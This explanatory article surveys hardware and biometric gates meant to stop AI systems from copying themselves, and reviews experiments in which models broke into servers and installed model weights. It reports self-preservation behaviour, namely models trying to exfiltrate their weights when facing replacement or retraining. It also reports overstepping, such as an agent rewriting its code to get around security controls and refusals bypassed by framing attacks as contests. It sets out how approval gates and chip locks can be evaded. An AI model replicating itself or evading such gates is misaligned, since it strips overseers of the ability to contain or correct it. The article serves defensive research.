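# Hardware and biometric gates on AI self-replication

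## What copying an AI involves and where a human gate could act

A hardware or biometric gate on AI self-replication is a device or procedure that stops an AI system from setting up a working copy of itself until a human supplies something hard to fake, such as a small hardware token, a cryptographic key that never leaves a sealed device, or a fingerprint that unlocks one. Self-replication here means that the system does every step of the copying without human help. It matters to people who study the loss of human control over AI because defenders cannot contain a spreading agent at a single point and have to disable every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports tests in which several freely downloadable models completed the whole process on deliberately vulnerable machines.

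### Weights, scaffold and instance

Training a language model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues ran it on two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Weights alone only turn text into more text. To act, a model needs a scaffold, which consists of prompts, notes and software that passes the model's output to a command line or browser and feeds back the result. A running session of the model is called an instance, and one loaded set of weights can serve many instances at once.

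"Copy" can mean several things. An agent that opens a second session on the same server makes a new instance without moving anything and with almost no extra resources. Copying the weights to another disk makes a new file, which does nothing until someone loads it. Self-replication also needs a new machine. In its RepliBench test suite, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a copy as "serving a set of model weights and running an agent script", and scores whether that copy can then repeat the task.

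A system can also make a successor instead of a duplicate. Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. Unless its scaffold gives it access to the weight file, it has to generate text and train a fresh network on it. Hintze tried this with a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters. After training on two billion tokens, which took about two days on one rented processor, the successor had roughly a third of the original model's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. A fitted curve levelled off at about 0.41 of the original's margin, though a straight line fitted the data as well. The method also used the original's full probabilities for each next token, which someone who sees only the text does not have. Copying the file requires no training and loses nothing, so for a large model the file is the thing to guard,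 at least at present prices.

Philosophers ask which of these things, if any, is the AI itself. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, cites six candidates: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the system with its scaffold. A gate can check a file, a key or a chip, but it cannot detect that a different model is carrying on the same project. This matters in practice because users reach Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 only over a network, and neither can transfer its own weights. In tests by Air and colleagues, both installed Qwen's weights on the new machine instead.

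### From one machine to the next

AISI divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. An agent first has to find a machine with enough graphics memory to run the model and enough disk to hold it. It then needs to gain access to run code there, by renting the machine, using an account someone has given it, or breaking in. It copies the weights, scaffold and prompts to the machine, starts the software that loads the weights and answers requests, and checks that the new model responds. If it then launches an agent there with the original instructions, the cycle starts again and no longer depends on the first machine.

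Transferring the weights is the most conspicuous step. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that security experts think hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect such a transfer, but add that transfers like this are routine wherever people work with models. In some of their runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public site instead of sending them. The size of the weights therefore slows copying, but less so as capable models get smaller.

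A human gate could act at four places on this path. The machine that holds the weights could keep them unreadable from outside, so that the model runs there but no program can export the file. The owner could encrypt the file so that only particular chips can use it. The chips could require a licence, a signed and limited permission, to run any model. Finally, the process could require a human to approve the request. Approval has an effect only if exporting the weights, decrypting them or licensing the chips depends on it, so a rule that demands explicit human approval before an AI copies itself needs at least one of those mechanisms.

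The mechanisms also differ in the kinds of copy they reach:

| Kind of copy | Gate on reading the weights out | Gate on using them on a chip | Gate on running the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session on the same server | No effect, since nothing leaves the machine | No effect, since this chip can already use the weights | Limits only the total amount of computing |
| New file on another disk | Stops it | The file exists but is useless | No effect |
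| Working model on a new machine | Stops it, unless the weights are public | Stops it, unless a readable version exists elsewhere | Stops it if the new chip needs a licence |
| Taught successor | No effect, since only outputs leave | No effect, since the new weights carry no lock | Stops it if the training chips need a licence |

Only the licence applies to public weights and to successors that an AI has taught. It applies because it controls everything the chip computes, a much wider power than control over one model.

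### Removable checks and needed secrets

Anyone who can read a string of bits can duplicate it. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, told the music industry to accept "the intrinsic copyability of digital files". An industry group had just offered $10,000 to anyone who could strip its protection from sample songs. Academic researchers claimed to have broken four of its six schemes, and the group conceded that two had been broken. Schneier also argued that one skilled person is enough, because that person can publish the unprotected file, or a tool that strips the protection, for everyone else to use. The same would hold for one readable copy of a model's weights. Since a gate cannot stop the weights from being duplicated, it has to make the duplicates useless.

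Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of *Security Engineering*, recalls working in 1981 for a company whose stock-control program stopped every few months and displayed a fault number and a request to phone technical support. If the caller said they were from the customer that held the licence, the company gave them a password for the next few months. This human approval gate worked mainly because the clerk who phoned did not understand it. Someone who did could use a debugger, a tool for stepping through code, to find and delete every call to the protection routine.

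The same attack worked on many dongles, devices that vendors required customers to plug into their computers. The simplest dongles held a serial number, and the most common kind answered a challenge. In both cases the program only checked the dongle, and an attacker could remove the check. Some expensive dongles carried out a critical part of the computation, so deleting code could not make the program work without them. Anderson concludes that critical code has to sit somewhere it can't be copied, whether in a dongle, on a licence server or in the cloud, or hobbyists will break the scheme sooner or later.

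The strength of any gate on AI replication depends on whether it only checks for human approval or withholds something the model needs to run. Suppose the program that loads a model first checks a token for human approval. An agent that controls the machine can edit the program to skip the check, or load the weights with other software. If the disk instead holds only encrypted weights and the token holds the key, removing the check leaves the agent with 119 gigabytes of encrypted data it can't read. A fingerprint reader that only reports a match can be bypassed like the first check, but one whose match lets a sealed device release or use a key protects something the computation needs.

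A key is also a string of bits, commonly 32 bytes long, so anyone who can read it can copy it. Sending 32 bytes produces none of the traffic that might reveal the transfer of a whole model. Once the key leaks, every existing encrypted copy becomes usable. The key therefore has to be kept in hardware that uses it without revealing it, such as a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine for storing keys. The weights also need protection after decryption, because a chip needs them in usable form to compute with them. Designers look to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor designed so that the rest of the machine cannot read their memory. The gate is therefore only as strong as the hardware protecting the key and weights while they are in use, since the encryption is rarely the weak part.

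### How a device recognises an approval

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can recover it. In one common form, keys come in pairs, and the owner shares the public key but keeps the private key secret. Only the private key can decrypt data encrypted with the public key. The owner can also use such a pair to sign messages, by computing a number called a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing it without the private key is infeasible. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

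A valid signature stays valid, so an attacker could record an approval and present it again later. To prevent this, the device that asks for approval includes a nonce, a random number used only once, in its request and accepts only a signature that covers that number. In remote attestation, a chip uses a private key that it does not release to sign a statement of what it is and what code it is running. A distant computer checks the statement before sending anything secret.

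An approved copy could then run as follows:

1. A new machine asks the device that guards the weights' key for permission to run the model, and the device sends back a nonce.
2. The new machine's chip returns an attestation that covers the nonce and a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip.
3. The guarding device checks the attestation and puts the request, with a second nonce, to a human, who unlocks a token with a touch or a fingerprint. The token signs the request.
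4. The guarding device checks that signature, encrypts the weights' key with the chip's public key, and sends it.

Someone who intercepts the last message cannot read it, since only that chip can decrypt it. But someone who stole the chip's attestation key could imitate the chip in software and receive the weights' key in readable form. The cryptography also does not verify that the human understood the request. If the agent controls the screen that displays the request, it may obtain a valid signature for something the human did not mean to allow.

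### Where the idea comes from

The idea of controlling a replicator by withholding something it needs predates language models, and its best-developed form comes from nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned of runaway self-replicating machines, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". His proposed assembler, like a living cell, carried a complete set of plans for itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of physical machines that copy themselves, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that a replicator need not carry its own plans. In what they call the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. Replication therefore stops if the operator ends the broadcast. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing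 Systems* describes Merkle's version as a robot arm whose controller is just a receiver.

Freitas and Merkle attribute the "inherent safety" of the arrangement to the ability to keep the replicator physically separate from a vital resource, which may be information or a special part they call a vitamin. They compare the arrangement to a cell, where ribosomes build proteins from messages that the nucleus sends out. They cite an experiment in which blocking one type of message cut production of one protein by 98%.

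The book also describes ways designers can vary control over replication, including whether the instructions are on board or come from outside, and how much of the process humans control rather than automatic systems. Every approval gate for AI raises the second question. Freitas and Merkle distinguish a veto that an outsider can exercise from one that designers build into the replicator. Their example of an outside veto is the rulebook of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, which requires a robot's drive and weapons to lose power within one second after the transmitter stops sending. A chip licence that lapses unless someone renews it works the same way. Their example of a built-in veto is genetically modified crops that breeders designed, with only limited success, not to spread their genes.

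Freitas and Merkle both helped draft the Foresight Guidelines of 1999–2000, a voluntary code for molecular nanotechnology. According to their summary, the code recommended devices that need broadcast transmissions to replicate, and in some cases to operate. It also recommended dependence on an artificial fuel or vitamin, built-in termination dates, encrypted plans and audit trails.

An AI agent that reaches its model over a network already resembles this architecture. Its scaffold may spread to a thousand machines, but it can do nothing on any of them if the provider closes the connection and it cannot connect to another model. An agent with a copy of its own weights is closer to the living cell. The comparison is weaker if the agent resists control, because a capable agent, unlike a simple constructor, can look for the plans it lacks. The design was also never tested in nanotechnology. The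 assembler that Freitas and Merkle describe was a proposal, and *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported Drexler's argument that large-scale molecular manufacture does not need self-replicating machines.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) brought into AI policy the idea of chips that prevent anyone from copying a trained model unless the original is deleted first. The proposal, in an appendix of research questions, was meant to let someone control the total number of AI systems, or the number above some level of capability, if their spread would do harm. Brundage and colleagues thought this more feasible for specialised AI chips than for computers in general. They also noted that secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, that to their knowledge nobody had developed any specifically for AI, and that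 manufacturers might undermine the security of their own products.

Such a chip would allow a model to be moved but not copied. To keep the number of copies from growing, the sending chip must check an attestation that the receiving chip enforces the same rule before it releases any weights. After one transfer to an ordinary processor, the weights could be copied without restriction. The weights must also never have existed in readable form anywhere else, but training runs and backups both tend to leave readable versions behind. Anderson notes that software customers often insisted on being able to make backups, and the operator of a model that was very expensive to train would surely insist too.

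Contributors to online AI safety forums have debated the same idea under the name "uncopyable" AI. One asked for research into preventing a future general AI from copying itself, since copies would help it avoid shutdown, use more computers and cooperate with itself. The questioner wanted something sturdier than withholding permission, expecting people to give such a system full access to their machines straight away. The main objection was that no classical computer can stop an adversary from copying data the adversary can read. Encryption can make the data useless, and some forms allow computation on data while it stays encrypted, but the protection then depends on withholding the key, which is another way of withholding permission. Another contributor answered that hardware security modules already exist, and that a similar device could store and run a model without offering any way to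 extract its weights. The objector thought that this was also a matter of permission.

The objection is logically correct, and it is a useful guard against claims that a design has made copying impossible. But it overlooks where the permission is enforced. An operating system's permissions are settings on the machine, and an agent with full access can change them. That access does not extend to a key inside a separate device, provided that the device really keeps the key in and that whoever controls the device does not release it on request. The questioner's worry about careless users then applies to the people who hold the tokens.

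In a second exchange, one contributor argued that blocking an AI from copying itself on a large scale could buy a little time, because such copying is one way an AI below human level might gain enough computing power to surpass humans. The contributor thought this would help only if AI spent a significant period below human level, if it preferred copying or modifying its own weights to manipulating people or training a successor from scratch, and if humanity did something useful with the delay. Even then, the contributor expected only a small improvement in the odds.

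## Experiments in which AI systems copied themselves

### The first tests

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B a scaffold for operating a computer and told them to replicate. Over ten trials, Llama produced a separate, functioning copy 50% of the time and Qwen 90%. When a file was missing or two programs conflicted, the models often worked around the problem, for instance by ending the conflicting program or restarting the system. In one version of the test, the model also had to program its copy to replicate in turn.

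In March 2025 the Fudan group extended the test to 32 systems, and 11 of them succeeded. Some had as few as 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. One model the group tested, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues, who cite that figure, point out that the agent had access to the target from the start. The Fudan tests therefore measured whether a model could install its own software on a machine it could already access, with no gate to get past.

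RepliBench (2025) tests the parts of self-replication separately. AISI wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five leading models. It concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but could do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. In 15 of the 20 families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's interface. According to AISI, they did worse at setting up copies on the new machines and keeping them running. They also struggled with the identity checks that some providers require of new customers.

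AISI warned that an agent could succeed at every part when tested separately and still fail at the whole task. Errors accumulate, so an agent that passes each of eight steps 90% of the time will complete all eight only 43% of the time.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the Berkeley safety group Palisade Research, published what they believe is the first test to combine breaking into a machine with copying a model onto it. Each agent received a single prompt with the address of a target server and instructions to break in and install a working model there, along with its scaffold and instructions. No human helped after that. The researchers built the target web applications with one easily exploited weakness each and no defences. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

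| Model doing the work | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
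| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 cannot transfer their own weights, so the researchers put Qwen's files on the starting machine for them to install. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another model, whereas the Qwen models copied themselves.

Air and colleagues' headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it more than doubles GPT-5.4's rate. The 33% results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are also hard to compare, because the samples were small, the models used different scaffolds, and GPT-5.4 had a much larger model to install. The 95% confidence intervals are about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4, based on 36 runs, and 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B, based on 48.

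Anthropic's models could already break into these easy targets, and their recent progress came in the later steps. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, transferred the weights in 35 of 36. The models got better at moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software running. Companies train their models to do this kind of ordinary technical work well, so a gate can't rely on models staying bad at it.

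Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run, started again from there and pointed the new copy at a different target. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs. In a separate demonstration, they gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next. The researchers then stopped it. They had prepared all four machines and set each one up to lead to the next, and one chain can't establish a success rate.

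### A worm with its own model

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop one by repairing the flaws it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm they built that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each with at least one planted weakness, and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, the worm installed itself on 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network, and took about five days to reach half.

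The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of its attempts. Attempts to gain full control succeeded 44% of the time, and the worm then installed a running copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. The model kept making syntax errors when it wrote the installation commands itself, so the researchers built tools that did most of the installation and left the model to handle any problems.

In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark gives an overall success rate of about 37%, which matches the product of his rates for the three stages (roughly 80%, 53% and 88%). The 53% is close to an average that counts every machine equally. The paper's figure for that stage is 44%, which counts every attempt equally and lowers the product to about 32%. Both overall rates are for one attempt at one machine. The worm reached well over half the network because it could try again from somewhere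 else.

In the runs behind the 61.8% figure, the copies did not include a model. The researchers had only 30 graphics processors for many simultaneous experiments, so they ran the model on a shared pool, and each new copy of the worm was a scaffold that sent its requests there. Even in the intended design, only five of the 33 machines would have had a processor able to hold the model, and the other 28 would have relied on those five. Guan and colleagues tested the transfer of the model separately, on machines with real graphics processors, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The main result is therefore good evidence that an agent can spread its scaffold through a badly defended network, but the evidence that it can spread its weights is weaker.

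In the laboratory, the agent rewrote its own code on several occasions after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. Guan and colleagues decided that no protection inside the agent's virtual machine could count as a barrier, so they put all containment in the underlying host system, which the agent could not reach. One layer of containment was a cryptographic attestation service that kept the worm from starting outside the test network. This service is a working gate on replication, but a modest one, because it was meant to prevent accidents. The experiment also confirms that the lesson of the dongles that programs merely checked applies to AI agents.

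### Televisions and other household devices

Graphics processors big enough for these models are rare outside data centres, which limits where a copy can go. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether cheap household devices could be used instead. They based their answer on separate experiments that nobody has yet combined.

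In one experiment, the team split Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two of the model's layers. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes.

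In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to get a model server running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that passing notes from one generation of attempts to the next raised the model's success rate from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

The test of spreading used eight emulated Android devices running in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on such a device. It worked from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each target instead of a copy of itself. No other open-weight model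 in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

The models small enough to fit on the devices therefore can't do the whole job. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. They expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and write that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after".

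The forecast uses a general index of model ability, so it assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's score would also match its reliability on this particular job. It also gives little indication of how fast models would spread. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, on the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new host and Gemma would need 71 to 150. Anthropic compared a population of such copies with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them TV boxes. A network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors.

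Tom's Hardware also calculated that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. But the copies would share that work as they multiplied. If the number of hosts doubled every three days and none were lost, it would pass two million in about nine weeks. Slow copying gives defenders time to respond, but it doesn't by itself keep the number of copies small.

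### What outside experts made of the tests

Security specialists have mostly accepted these results but doubt that they would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security who took no part in the Palisade work, said Palisade had tested models in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he points to the weaknesses the researchers had planted and expects far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that real web applications rarely expose login details as theirs did, and that the agents already knew which server to attack. They think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which they did not test.

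The same criticism applies to the later studies. Guan and colleagues ran no antivirus or intrusion detection on their network, and every machine could reach every other. Anthropic left the entry point to its emulated devices without authentication and called the result an upper bound on real-world success, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports.

O'Reilly also objected that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would be easy to detect, comparing it to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Air and colleagues answer that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intruder. But that median covers intruders of all kinds, many of them much harder to detect, so it doesn't show how long such a transfer would go unnoticed. The objection is strong against an agent that carries a large model everywhere, but weaker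 against the design of Guan and colleagues, in which most infected machines never receive a model.

In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, noted that Anthropic's network was emulated and trivial to break into. He also thought "self-replicating" was something of a misnomer, because a model spread over many devices doesn't leave a complete copy on each. He expects real attackers to install a small coordination program that takes its instructions from elsewhere. If he is right, the weights will stay on a few machines and a much smaller program will spread.

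The experts disagree less about the direction of progress than about its timing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027, several months later than Anthropic's forecast. One commentator on the Palisade results told Live Science that the new development was the trajectory of Anthropic's models, which rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months. That rise is large enough to hold up despite any objections about sample size, but it was measured against the same easy target and doesn't show progress against hard ones.

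All these copies were made on machines that researchers had set up for the experiments. In May 2026, O'Reilly knew of no one who had done this outside a test environment with a locally run language model. In October, Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reported Anthropic saying that its experiments had not shown a fully autonomous AI spreading across real household devices.

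### Three routes to a copy

An AI agent can start running on a new machine in three ways. It can copy its own weights there, install another model's weights, or move only its scaffold and keep using a model that runs elsewhere. A gate on the model's own weights affects only the first.

The Fudan models and Palisade's Qwen models copied their own weights, and so did the worm in its 32 separate trials. A gate would not have stopped any of them, because all these models are free to download. Some Palisade agents fetched the files from a public site without any suggestion from the researchers. Such a gate is meant for a closed model that tries to take its own weights off its company's servers, where limits on outgoing data may also block this. None of the full replication experiments tested that case. RepliBench came closest, with separate tasks on getting weights out.

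Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 each installed a model other than itself. Keeping Anthropic's weights in the most secure hardware available would not have prevented any of Opus 4.6's 29 successes, because those weights never had to move. With this method, the copy is only as capable as the model the agent installs. A chain that began with Opus 4.6, which had a success rate of 81%, would continue with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had a success rate of 19% against the same target. This loss of capability shrinks as open-weight models improve, and only gates on chips or rules about open-weight models would affect this route.

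The scaffold alone is far easier to move than the model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers agents like those people run with OpenClaw, a popular scaffold. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is about 50 kilobytes of text files that hold its instructions, memories and character. To replicate, an agent needs to copy these files to another computer and arrange access to a model, which it can rent from a company over the network. The files are more than two million times smaller than the weights that Palisade's agents moved, so nobody would notice the transfer by its size.

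The rented model's weights stay where they are, and every gate on them stays intact. The agent needs a human institution to provide an account and a way to pay for it. In the nearest measurements, made by AISI, models were good at obtaining computing power but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running. In the worm design of Guan and colleagues, most machines would also depend on a remote model, but the worm would steal the computing power instead of renting it, so there would be no company that could close its account.

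In *Persona self-replication experiment*, researchers gave a persona, a stable character that a model had taken on, access to a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to services that let customers train existing models further. The persona directed its own transfer onto an ordinary GPT-4o and, somewhat less faithfully, onto Llama 70B, which has a different architecture. Its own account of what to preserve worked better than a selection that the researchers had guided. The transfer changed the new host's weights but did not require moving the original's weights, so a gate that guards a weights file would not have detected it.

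### Ability and inclination

In all the main tests, researchers either told the model to replicate or built it into an agent designed to do so. The success rates therefore measure how well models can replicate when asked, and are almost no evidence of whether they would try it unprompted.

Other studies, summarised by Air and colleagues, tested whether models are inclined to replicate. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending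 on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

Each of these designs gave the model both a reason to copy itself and an easy opportunity. AISI, by contrast, reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Most likely, current models don't set out to copy themselves in ordinary use, but some will do it when copying looks like a sensible step towards a goal. Air and colleagues expect this to become more common as companies train models to pursue goals that take longer, because an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish. The experiments so far neither confirm nor refute this theoretical prediction.

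Refusals offer little protection. In Palisade's tests, the Qwen models often refused to attack a server, calling it "unauthorized access", but they did so inconsistently, and the researchers could get past the refusals by presenting the task as a security contest or a safety evaluation. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. Canal told Engadget that his company, working with the research group FAR.AI, found that practically any method one can look up for removing a model's safeguards works.

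A gate that requires human approval has the advantage of working the same way whatever the model's motives are, but the humans' motives matter much more. Air and colleagues distinguish an agent that replicates on its own initiative from a worm that a criminal or a government releases on purpose. An approval requirement could stop the rogue agent if the agent needs a token that it can't obtain or trick someone into using. But it won't stop a worm if the person who releases it also holds the token, because that person wants the worm to spread and will approve every copy.

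## Software dongles and model weights locked to a chip

Software companies were using plug-in dongles by the early 1980s, mostly to protect expensive specialist software, such as packages for design, printing and music production. Users of mainstream software strongly resisted them, and customers whose dongle breaks or goes missing are locked out of software they paid for. Dongles are the longest commercial trial of requiring a physical token to run a copy, which some people now propose for AI.

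### Three kinds of dongle

With the simplest kind of dongle, the program only checks that the device is present. Some developers use ordinary USB flash drives and check the drive's serial number. With a second kind, the program sends the dongle a number, and the dongle uses a secret to compute the reply. The secret stays inside, so nobody can clone the dongle just by reading what is stored on it. An attacker can bypass either kind by editing the program to skip the check. Attackers have also left the program unchanged and written a driver (the software through which a computer communicates with a device) that imitates the dongle.

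The third kind keeps part of the program, or the keys that decrypt it, inside the device. Modern dongles have their own processor and memory, and a vendor can move thousands of lines of code into one. The computer sends data to the dongle and gets back results. Without the dongle, the program is missing that code, and an attacker has to work out what it did. A simple unit conversion could be identified from a few results, but a long calculation with many hidden steps would be much harder to reconstruct.

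Game consoles show another way for a token to fail. Some consoles contain a chip that accepts only licensed cartridges. Two unlicensed games, *Super 3D Noah's Ark* and *Little Red Hood*, got past it without forging or removing anything. They used an adapter that connected to a licensed cartridge, so the console found a genuine token and started the game. An AI agent on a computer with a genuine dongle plugged in would pass the dongle's check in the same way. The check proves that the dongle is connected, but it does not show that anyone approved the request unless a human has to do something each time.

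Every customer receives the same program, so one edited copy works for everybody, as Schneier warned the music industry. A software company can survive this because many customers keep paying. A self-replicating AI is harder to contain because the first unlocked copy can make the rest. A lock that defeats 99% of attackers may be a commercial success, but it would fail to contain an AI if the other 1% released a working copy. Legal terms do not reliably prevent leaks either. Meta required people to agree to conditions before receiving the weights of its LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online in 2023.

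### Networks trained around a secret key

Researchers have tried to build the third kind of dongle into neural networks, so that a network gives wrong answers without its key. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed the best-known design, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). The developer publishes the locked weights for anyone to download, but only customers with a chip containing the key can use them properly.

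A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a further function. The most common function, called ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. HPNN gives some of the neurons a secret bit K, which is either 0 or 1, and computes

z = (−1)^K × (w·x + b)

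before the ReLU, where x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for the constant. If K is 0, nothing changes. If K is 1, the sign flips, so a neuron that would have passed on a number passes on zero, and the reverse. The developer chooses the key before training, and training then adjusts all the weights to suit those flips. The extra work when the network runs is only a change of sign.

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped by 73% to 80% without the key, across several types of network and several test datasets. They also found that the lock withstood fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the locked network further to repair it. An attacker who started from a random wrong key needed more computing power than training a new network from scratch would take.

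That result covers an attacker who has only the published file. Customers also own a chip that runs the network correctly. At a conference in June 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues presented *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, which describes an attack for a customer who cannot read the key from the chip but can give the chip chosen inputs and see the outputs. The attack recovered every bit of the key in all 12 tests, on a single workstation with one graphics card. The table gives the result for the longest key tested on each network. The first two networks read handwritten digits, and the other two sort small photographs into ten classes.

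| Network | Key length | Accuracy with the right key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Questions put to the chip | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | 128 bits | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 bits | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 196 bits | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 bits | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

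The results in the fourth column are as damaging to HPNN as those in the last. On the two larger networks, a random wrong key lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a thief would hardly need the right one. This conflicts with the large drops that Chakraborty and colleagues reported. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues attached each key bit to a single neuron, so even 196 bits affected only a small part of a large network. Li and colleagues suggest building the key into the chip's arithmetic units so that each bit affects more neurons, but they left this to future work. They also argue that their attack extends to obvious variations on HPNN, such as replacing the sign flip with another operation or changing individual weights.

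Later designs do not need a stored key. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns small manufacturing differences between chips into a number specific to each chip. For example, when a chip is powered on, its memory cells settle into a pattern of ones and zeros that is largely the same each time but differs from chip to chip. *RBNN* (2021) proposed using this pattern to lock networks on phones and other cheap devices, which often have no secure place to store a key. *Older and Wiser* (2024) uses the ageing of transistors to distinguish authorised chips from unauthorised ones, and its tests included a recent type of vision transformer.

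A chip-specific key does not protect a network if an attacker can infer the key from the network's behavior. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure* (2025) describes an attack on a scheme that swapped columns of a network's weights according to a key from the chip's physical unclonable function (PUF). The attack used changes in the network's accuracy to recover 85% of the key in a couple of minutes. With that much of the key, the network classified handwritten digits with 93% accuracy, compared with 96% for the original.

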